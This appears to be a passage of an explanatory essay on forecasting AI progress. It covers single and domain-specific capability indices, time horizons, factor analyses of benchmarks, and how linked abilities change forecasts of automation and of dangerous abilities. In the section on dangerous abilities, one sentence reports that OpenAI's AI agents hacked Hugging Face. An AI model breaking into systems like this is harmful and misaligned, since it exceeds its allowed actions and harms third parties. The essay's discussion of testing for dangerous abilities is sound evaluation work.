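Ho and colleagues looked for benchmarks on which their formula predicted badly. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. A single capability can't produce this pattern, because changing it moves a model's predicted scores on both benchmarks in the same direction.

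The errors can be large even on ordinary text benchmarks. In an earlier version of the index, Epoch AI scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking at 136.2 and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output at 136.4. On a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, Claude got 22 per cent and the Llama model got 51 per cent.

One remedy is to calculate a separate index for each domain. Epoch AI's software and mathematics indices, described in *Domain-specific ECI*, keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit but re-estimate each model's capability using only benchmarks in that domain. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well at mathematics as we would expect from a model with a general index of 160. At the current rate of progress, the model's mathematics is about four months ahead of its overall level.

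Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) suggests that Claude's shortfall in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores. GPT-6 Astra leans towards mathematics, with a score of 170 there and 164 in software. The general trend for September 2026, when it was new, is about 166, so an evaluator who knew only the trend would have underestimated its mathematics score by about 4 points and overestimated its software score by about 2.

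Neither kind of index can predict an actual score on a benchmark that no model has taken, because the benchmark's difficulty and slope are unknown. Suppose the slope is 4 and a model's capability is 2.65. The model should score 73 per cent if the difficulty is 2.4, but only 27 per cent if it is 2.9. Results from a few models help to estimate these, but Ho and colleagues suspect that their own estimates of difficulty are too high for the newest benchmarks, on which hardly any model has yet done well. Zhou and colleagues rate what the questions demand, so they don't need other models' scores on the new benchmark.

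### Time horizons in other domains

An evaluator can use a model's time horizon to predict its performance on a new task by estimating how long the task takes people, but only if tasks of the same length are about equally hard for the model in every domain. METR's original measure covered only software and research tasks. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found similar exponential growth in other domains but at different absolute levels. By 2026 it expected horizons on economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

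Operating a computer was an early example. Epoch AI noted that the typical task on the OSWorld benchmark took people about 112 seconds. The best systems then completed only a little over 40 per cent, so their 50 per cent horizon was probably under two minutes. METR had recently measured a horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on software, at least 30 times as long. AI could handle even longer tasks when searching text, where it could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

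Astra's result on OSWorld 2.0 suggests that the gap in computer use has since narrowed. But a forecaster who applies the software horizon to another kind of work could still be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Task length only partly predicts success, even among METR's own tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So although its success rate is 50 per cent near its horizon, the outcome on many individual tasks is almost certain. Evaluators would predict its performance much better if they found out what the failed tasks have in common.

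METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result. The human completion times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

### A few dimensions instead of one

Using several numbers predates Epoch AI's index. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed observational scaling laws. A scaling law describes how performance improves as developers use more training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Researchers usually found such laws by training a series of increasingly large models, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues used existing models' benchmark scores instead.

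They reduced the scores to a few principal components, which explained much of the variation. Within a family of models built in the same way, each component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A forecaster could therefore use a family's smaller models to estimate the components of a larger one, and predict its scores from those. With two components, a simple version of the prediction is

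score = σ(w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ − d)

The weights w differ between benchmarks, so benchmarks no longer have to rank models in the same order. Suppose C₁ is general ability and C₂ is a tilt towards coding and away from images:

| Model | C₁ | C₂ | Coding (w = 1 and 1) | Images (w = 1 and −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| B | 1.5 | −1 | 62% | 92% |

With d set to zero, A is better at coding and B is better at images, but a single index has to put one model ahead on both.

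Later work has relied less on compute, partly because developers often keep it secret. Ho and colleagues left compute out of their index, then examined how the two are related. In three families of Meta's Llama models, ten times as much compute added between 0.28 and 0.46 units of capability. A forecast that uses the slope from another family can therefore be far off, and a new training method can shift capability at every level of compute.

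Ho and colleagues also went back to a single dimension, which let them cover more models and a longer period with incomplete data. They call this a simplification and suggest that others build a version with several dimensions. Testing whether the extra dimensions improve predictions would require leaving a benchmark out of the analysis and trying to predict scores on it.

### Do economic benchmarks measure something different?

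Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran that test on leaderboard data from the company Artificial Analysis, captured in July 2026 and covering 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning that they imitate paid work or tasks that require using tools. These are GDPval, which compares the quality of professional work; Terminal-Bench v2.1, which tests work at the command line; and two simulations of customer service, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

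In a structural test, Zhu examined whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. All the correlations between benchmarks were positive, averaging 0.79, and the first component captured 79.4 per cent of the variance. The first two eigenvalues were 9.53 and 0.91. The second was below the parallel analysis threshold of 1.57, so the analysis supported only one factor.

Release date explained about half the variation in that factor, so Zhu removed the time trend from every benchmark, much as Kearns had removed the effect of model size. Parallel analysis still kept one factor. Under the rule fixed in advance, the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

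When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. If that factor is real, it covers more than economic work, because a harder set of command-line tasks, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, also loaded on it at 0.82, and a test of broad knowledge that penalises invented answers loaded at 0.69.

The predictive test hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Zhu divided the models into five groups and predicted each group using factors and weights estimated from the other four, so that no model's result could influence its own prediction. The table shows the results for different kinds of information, averaged over the four economic benchmarks. Errors are in standard deviations:

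| Information used | Typical error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 0.741 | 0.459 |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 0.771 |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 0.808 |
| Three factors plus facts about the model | 0.438 | 0.800 |

Three factors predicted better than the average did. The squared error fell by 0.037, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.019 to 0.055, and the result was almost the same when Zhu kept only one configuration of each base model. The gain is small in practice. On a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error would fall from 9.5 points to 8.7.

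The gain extends to the eight non-economic benchmarks, where it averaged 0.048, so the extra factors describe something about the whole battery. The first factor alone predicted very poorly, with an R² of 0.11. Zhu reports that the scores don't determine this factor's direction well, which suggests that a plain average can be a safer single index than a factor.

Those results used ridge regression, which predicts a score from a weighted sum and discourages extreme weights. Elastic net, another linear method, gave nearly the same gain. With two methods based on decision trees, the three factors instead increased the squared error by 0.23 and 0.18. This is probably because overall ability is spread across the three factors. A linear method can add them, but a tree divides models into groups using one factor at a time, and 96 models are too few to approximate a sum that way.

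The tree methods also predicted worse than ridge regression from the plain average, so the reversal probably has more to do with the methods than with the factors. Still, Zhu hadn't chosen a method in advance, so the evidence for several factors is weaker than the narrow interval suggests.

### How the two tests can disagree

The structural test asks whether a second factor is large enough to stand out from chance, while the predictive test asks whether using it reduces errors. A small factor can fail one and pass the other. Suppose twelve benchmarks form two groups of six, with correlations of 0.84 within a group and 0.74 between groups. We hide one benchmark and predict it either from the average of the other eleven or from two averages, one for each group:

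| | Invented battery | Zhu's battery |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 9.64 | 9.53 |
| Second eigenvalue | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| R² from one average | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| R² from several numbers | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The invented battery has two groups of benchmarks, yet both Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis would keep only one factor, because the first component leaves too little variance for a second, as in Krakauer's smaller battery. But the other five benchmarks in the hidden benchmark's group predict it best, and a plain average gives them too little weight. The example shows that the two results are compatible, though it doesn't show that Zhu's benchmarks fall into two such groups.

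Zhu recommends that anyone introducing a benchmark run two tests. The first is to remove the trend over time and check whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor. The second is to hide the benchmark's scores and check whether several factors predict them better than a simple average does, using a linear method and also reporting results from tree methods. In Zhu's scheme, a benchmark that passes both tests measures a new ability. If it passes only the second, it shares something with the other benchmarks beyond their general level, and if it passes neither, it only measures general progress again.

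The last verdict could be badly wrong, because a benchmark of an ability that no other test requires would also fail both. It would have no other benchmark to form a factor with, and no combination of the other scores could predict it. Zhu accepts that such a benchmark needs outside evidence, such as performance at real work. The R² helps to distinguish the cases. If the average of the other benchmarks predicts nearly all the differences in scores, the new benchmark is redundant, but if nothing predicts them, it may measure something new or merely be unreliable.

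### When one number is enough

One index is adequate for following overall progress, for comparing models that are far apart, and for estimating a missing score on a benchmark that has results for many similar models, if an error of about 10 points is acceptable. It can't separate close competitors. In the September data, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were all within 1.5 points of one another, and each score had a 90 per cent interval about 6 points wide. Someone choosing between them for coding would learn more from the software index.

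Several indices predict performance on a new task better than one does when the battery already includes related tests. Zhu's predictions had this advantage, because hiding one economic benchmark left the other three in place. Zhu didn't try hiding all four, which would be closer to the situation of a company that wants to use AI for an untested kind of work.

An evaluator can run that harder check before relying on a forecast. To find out whether text benchmarks predict performance on images, for instance, she can withhold every image benchmark, predict the scores from the text benchmarks, and compare the predictions with the real scores. The errors will be a better guide to the forecast's accuracy in an untested domain than the fit on familiar benchmarks. If they are too large for the decision she has to make, she needs to test the model on the task itself.

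## Forecasting milestones that need all abilities, or any one

Many AI milestones that people forecast involve several abilities. A system needs every ability a job requires to take over the whole job, but it may need only one, such as breaking into computer networks, to cause serious harm. A forecaster who assumes that a general factor makes all abilities advance together will tend to predict full automation too early and the first dangerous ability too late.

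### How ten forecasts combine

Suppose a job requires ten abilities, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being good enough by 2030. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them are good enough by then is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If either all ten or none will be good enough by then, the chance is 80 per cent.

Suppose ten dangerous abilities each have a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2030. If their arrivals are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. If they arrive together or not at all, the chance of at least one is 10 per cent.

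| Link between the abilities | All ten required abilities arrive | At least one dangerous ability arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 65% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 38% | 40% |
| Complete | 80% | 10% |

The middle row assumes that each ability arrives when a normally distributed quantity passes a threshold, and that any two of these quantities have a correlation of 0.5. Gaining one ability might also make others less likely, for example by using up a developer's budget. In the most extreme case, the chance of getting all ten required abilities would be zero, and at least one dangerous ability would be certain to arrive.

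### Uncertainty about arrival dates

This calculation depends on how a forecaster's uncertainty about one ability's arrival date relates to her uncertainty about the others. For example, learning that one ability would come late might lead her to expect the rest to come late too. Correlations between abilities across today's models don't settle whether it would.

In the invented group of models whose coding scores perfectly predicted their puzzle scores, all the models might process images in the same inadequate way. More of the usual training could bring coding to the required level next year, while solving the puzzles might require a new method that could take one year or twenty to develop. Conversely, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, so that ability has no correlation with any other across the two models, but it might still arrive at the same time as other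 missing abilities if they all depend on the same breakthrough.

Uncertainties about different abilities are linked when they have a common source. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that AI progress continues at its current pace, in which case each of the ten required abilities has a 95 per cent chance of arriving by 2030. If progress slows, each has a 20 per cent chance. Each ability then has an 80 per cent chance overall, and the chance of all ten arriving by 2030 is 48 per cent, assuming nothing else connects them.

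A forecaster can measure these links by asking herself how likely one ability is to arrive by 2030 if another does. The answer stays at 80 per cent if the abilities are independent, rises to 91 per cent in the example with two possible rates of progress, and reaches 100 per cent if the link is complete.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study of a similar question. Superforecasters, who have strong records on many kinds of questions, gave an 8 per cent chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18 per cent for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. They evidently thought that such AI would make the faster progress more likely, but still unlikely overall. The report mentions possible bottlenecks, such as ambiguous research goals and the time it takes to learn whether a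 new algorithm helps.

### What counts as general intelligence

Most definitions of AGI require many abilities, but they differ in how many and which. A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute uses a strict definition. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

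According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Combining the two expert medians gives only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050, so it would be wrong to quote 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not.

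Allowing a system to fail some tasks makes the definition easier to meet. In the ten-ability example, requiring only nine of the ten raises the chance from 11 to 38 per cent if the abilities are independent. But the panel's definition allows exceptions only within an occupation, so a single profession that AI can't master would delay AGI.

A definition of AGI used on the forecasting site Metaculus also requires robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that robotics is lagging, so AI might do remote work or help with scientific research before it meets this definition. It might also meet the definition but be unable to do most remote jobs, because the definition doesn't require long projects or new scientific insights. Forecasts of this milestone may therefore reflect expected progress in robotics more than expected progress in office work.

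### All tasks and all occupations

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Respondents' forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. For every occupation, the forecasts reached 50 per cent only by 2116, although the two milestones sound almost the same.

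The date for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks, because occupations are made up of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Adoption shouldn't explain the gap, because both questions told respondents to consider only what was feasible. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, describe the later date as requiring economic deployment, but the question's wording excluded that.

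Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. Only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated dates for four specific jobs and named another that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. In their 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues also suggest that some people may have thought about adoption despite the instructions, or included physical work when considering occupations but not tasks.

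The order of the questions could have changed how people thought about correlation. Someone who has just pictured a truck driver, a surgeon and a job that may be automated last is likely to see many separate obstacles. Someone who reads "every task" may instead think of one general level of ability that machines will eventually reach. This would explain the direction of the gap, but nobody has tested it.

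Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast dates for 32 individual tasks moved one year earlier on average, while the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. Respondents may have come to believe that abilities are more closely linked, which would bring forward the forecast for all of them without changing the forecasts for each. But the 32 tasks may not include the ones that respondents thought would take longest, so the shift could also have happened because respondents changed their forecasts for those tasks.

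The exact dates depend heavily on how the question is asked. For all tasks, respondents who gave a year for each stated probability put a 50 per cent chance at 17 years, while those who gave a probability for each stated year put it at 34. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the dates also depend on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. The gap between the milestones is more robust, since it exceeded 60 years in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

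The researchers also misjudged which abilities would come last. When they named the occupations they thought would be automated last, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers. They expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top journal and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists another round of the survey in 2024. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that round's median date for solving such a problem as about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

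### Bottlenecks in whole jobs

A milestone that needs all abilities is reached only when the slowest one to develop is ready. Mollick illustrates this in One Useful Thing with Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated twelve of them in two days, work that would take people about twelve years, and it was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data, which human reviewers routinely do. These gaps caused less than 1 per cent of the errors but were enough to prevent full automation.

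The case also shows that full automation can matter little to someone who wants the work done. A person still has to handle the exceptions, but twelve years of work now takes two days plus that person's time. A forecaster who reported only that AI couldn't produce a Cochrane review on its own would miss most of the change.

Mollick uses the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single weakness that holds back a whole system. AI models could already summarise a book well, but they had to build presentations by writing code, and the slides were dull. Once Google's image generator could draw each slide as a picture with readable text, presentations improved suddenly. Mollick therefore expects AI to advance in lurches as developers remove one bottleneck after another.

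Some bottlenecks have nothing to do with AI's abilities. Clinical trials need patients, who take time to recruit and monitor, so finding promising drugs ten times faster won't bring them to market ten times faster. Such delays belong in forecasts of AI's effects but not in forecasts of what it can do.

AI could also become better than people at everything while remaining uneven. Mollick attributes this view to Tomas Pueyo, who argues that human ability is mostly fixed while AI's keeps growing. If even the weakest AI ability eventually passes the human level, unevenness will delay full automation but not prevent it. Mollick replies that some gaps, such as the lack of lasting memory, may be harder to close than developers expect. They disagree about how fast the weakest abilities will improve, which we can't infer from a model's average score.

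### Surges or a broad rise

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI progress comes in surges. In a "crashing wave", AI goes quickly from almost always failing at tasks of a certain length to almost always succeeding, whereas in a "rising tide" it improves gradually on short and long tasks alike.

The researchers, most of them at MIT, took 6,648 tasks from the US government's database of occupations, wrote up to two examples of each, and had 41 models attempt them. People with relevant work experience made more than 60,000 evaluations. A response counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. The researchers then fitted the curve

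log[P / (1 − P)] = α + β × log₁₀(task time)

where P is the chance of success. Their estimate of β was −0.27, compared with −1.08 for METR's tasks. From a success rate of 60 per cent, making a task ten times longer reduces the rate to about 53 per cent with the first slope and 34 per cent with the second.

Newer models were better across the whole range of task lengths. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. Success rates varied by kind of work, from 50 per cent for legal tasks to 69 per cent for installation, maintenance and repair, but newer models improved by broadly similar amounts in most kinds. This is some evidence that progress on different text-based tasks has a common source.

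An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. This measure can be misleading when success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, because a small improvement then greatly extends the horizon. Mertens and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's tasks, but that success at any fixed task length rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

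Mertens and colleagues project that, if progress continues at the same pace, AI will reach success rates of 88 to 97 per cent on most of these tasks by 2030. They regard this as a fast scenario, because growth in computing power may slow. Even at those rates, AI wouldn't automate whole jobs, because someone would still have to find and fix the failures. If a job involves ten such tasks and success on each is independent, AI would complete all ten without edits 28 per cent of the time at the lower rate and 74 per cent at the higher one.

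The study also excluded much of what makes jobs hard to automate. It used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model might save at least 10 per cent of a worker's time. Every prompt then contained all the necessary information, and models couldn't open files or consult people. The missing steps in the Cochrane reviews were the kind of work this setup excludes. Mertens and colleagues therefore expect many jobs to change rather than disappear, with AI doing some tasks and people keeping others.

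MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) overstates the result. METR tested mostly software and research tasks, so progress could come in surges on those tasks while rising broadly across ordinary text work. The MIT data also end in the third quarter of 2025, before the sudden improvement in coding agents that Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, dates to the end of that year.

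A broad rise in abilities can still produce a lurch in success at whole jobs. Suppose a job takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. As the success rate on each step rises from 90 to 95 and then 99 per cent, the success rate on the whole job rises from 35 to 60 and then 90 per cent. Mollick's lurches and MIT's rising tide are therefore compatible, because they describe different units of work.

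### Why each dangerous ability needs its own test

To forecast dangerous abilities, a forecaster has to watch an AI's strongest abilities instead of its weakest. Wiblin counts complex real-world work among AI's remaining gaps, and describes a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Sometime after he recorded his assessment in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which didn't require them to be good at running a café.

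An average score can make the more dangerous of two models look safer. Suppose the safety threshold on each of ten tests is 80. One model scores 60 on all of them. Another scores 50 on nine and 95 on the tenth, which measures hacking. The first model has the higher average, 60 against 54.5, but only the second has crossed a threshold.

A general index can predict each score fairly well and still be a poor guide to whether a model will exceed at least one threshold. Suppose the index predicts a score of 65 on each of ten tests, with a typical error of 10 points, about the same as when Ho and colleagues predicted missing benchmark scores. If the errors are normally distributed, the model has a 7 per cent chance of exceeding a threshold of 80 on any given test. If they are also independent, it has a 50 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold on at least one test, even though every predicted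 score is well below 80.

Developers use such indices. Wiblin reports that the documents released with Anthropic's Claude Mythos include the company's own version of Epoch AI's index. An unexpected jump in the index is a good reason to test a model more thoroughly, but no index value can show that a model is unable to help with a particular kind of attack.

Running separate tests makes a false alarm more likely. If each of ten tests wrongly indicates a dangerous ability 5 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, at least one will do so about 40 per cent of the time. Evaluators can repeat any test that indicates a dangerous ability, preferably with new tasks. Averaging the results instead would reduce false alarms but also hide real dangers.

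Sarma and colleagues recommend tying decisions to specific, observable events. For cybersecurity, they would ask whether a new ability changes the balance between attackers and defenders, and for biology, whether existing safeguards still work. One trigger they suggest for reconsidering long forecasts is AI completing software projects that last several weeks. Redwood Research's estimates imply that AI had done this by March 2026 for software that is easy to check, but not for typical work at AI companies. A useful trigger therefore has to specify the kind of project as well as its length.

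### What the forecasting record supports

Sarma and colleagues also favour combining several imperfect indicators over relying on one. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines forecasts for five benchmarks related to AI research. The median forecasts were mostly close, but about 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking. This gives some support to forecasting abilities separately, because a single forecast of general progress could have been accurate and still missed the unexpected advance in a potentially dangerous ability.

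These forecasters weren't typical, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at all tasks by 2030. Other groups' forecasts were less accurate. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had overestimated it only slightly.

Todd was more optimistic than most but still underestimated AI progress. He predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent by September. He also predicted 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, and AI had reached 53 per cent a year before that date. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that the longest software task AI could complete 80 per cent of the time would be 3.4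 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours.

Several of Todd's forecasts for different abilities were too low for the same reason. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that had begun the previous year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends, and the faster trend continued. Multiplying those forecasts as if they were independent would have made the combined forecast even more pessimistic. However, the errors came from a single 18-month period, so they are closer to one observation of a shared surprise than to several.

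Todd also underestimated progress at low scores. If ability grows steadily, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10 to 12. A weak ability can therefore be improving quickly while its score hardly moves, which makes it easy to mistake for a lasting bottleneck.

Some supposed requirements turn out to be unnecessary. Many people in the industry thought coding agents would need continual learning or some other major design change before they became useful. Wiblin saw no progress on those problems, yet the agents improved anyway, apparently because more training reduced the error rate at each step. Todd had likewise expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new mathematical ideas.

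Including an unnecessary ability can make an otherwise sensible forecast place automation much too far in the future. Suppose eight abilities each have an 80 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, and two supposed bottlenecks each have a 20 per cent chance. If all ten are independent and necessary, the chance of automation by 2030 is 0.7 per cent. If AI can manage without the two bottlenecks, the chance is 17 per cent. Assuming that all abilities advance together has the opposite effect, making automation look closer.

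Todd's forecasts for the whole economy were among his more accurate ones. He and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and he finds that there hadn't been one. That is what we would expect if scores on individual abilities rise quickly but AI can do whole jobs only once its slowest-improving ability is good enough, though slow adoption would have the same effect. So the record doesn't justify moving every forecast date earlier, because a forecaster who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics could still have been right about employment.
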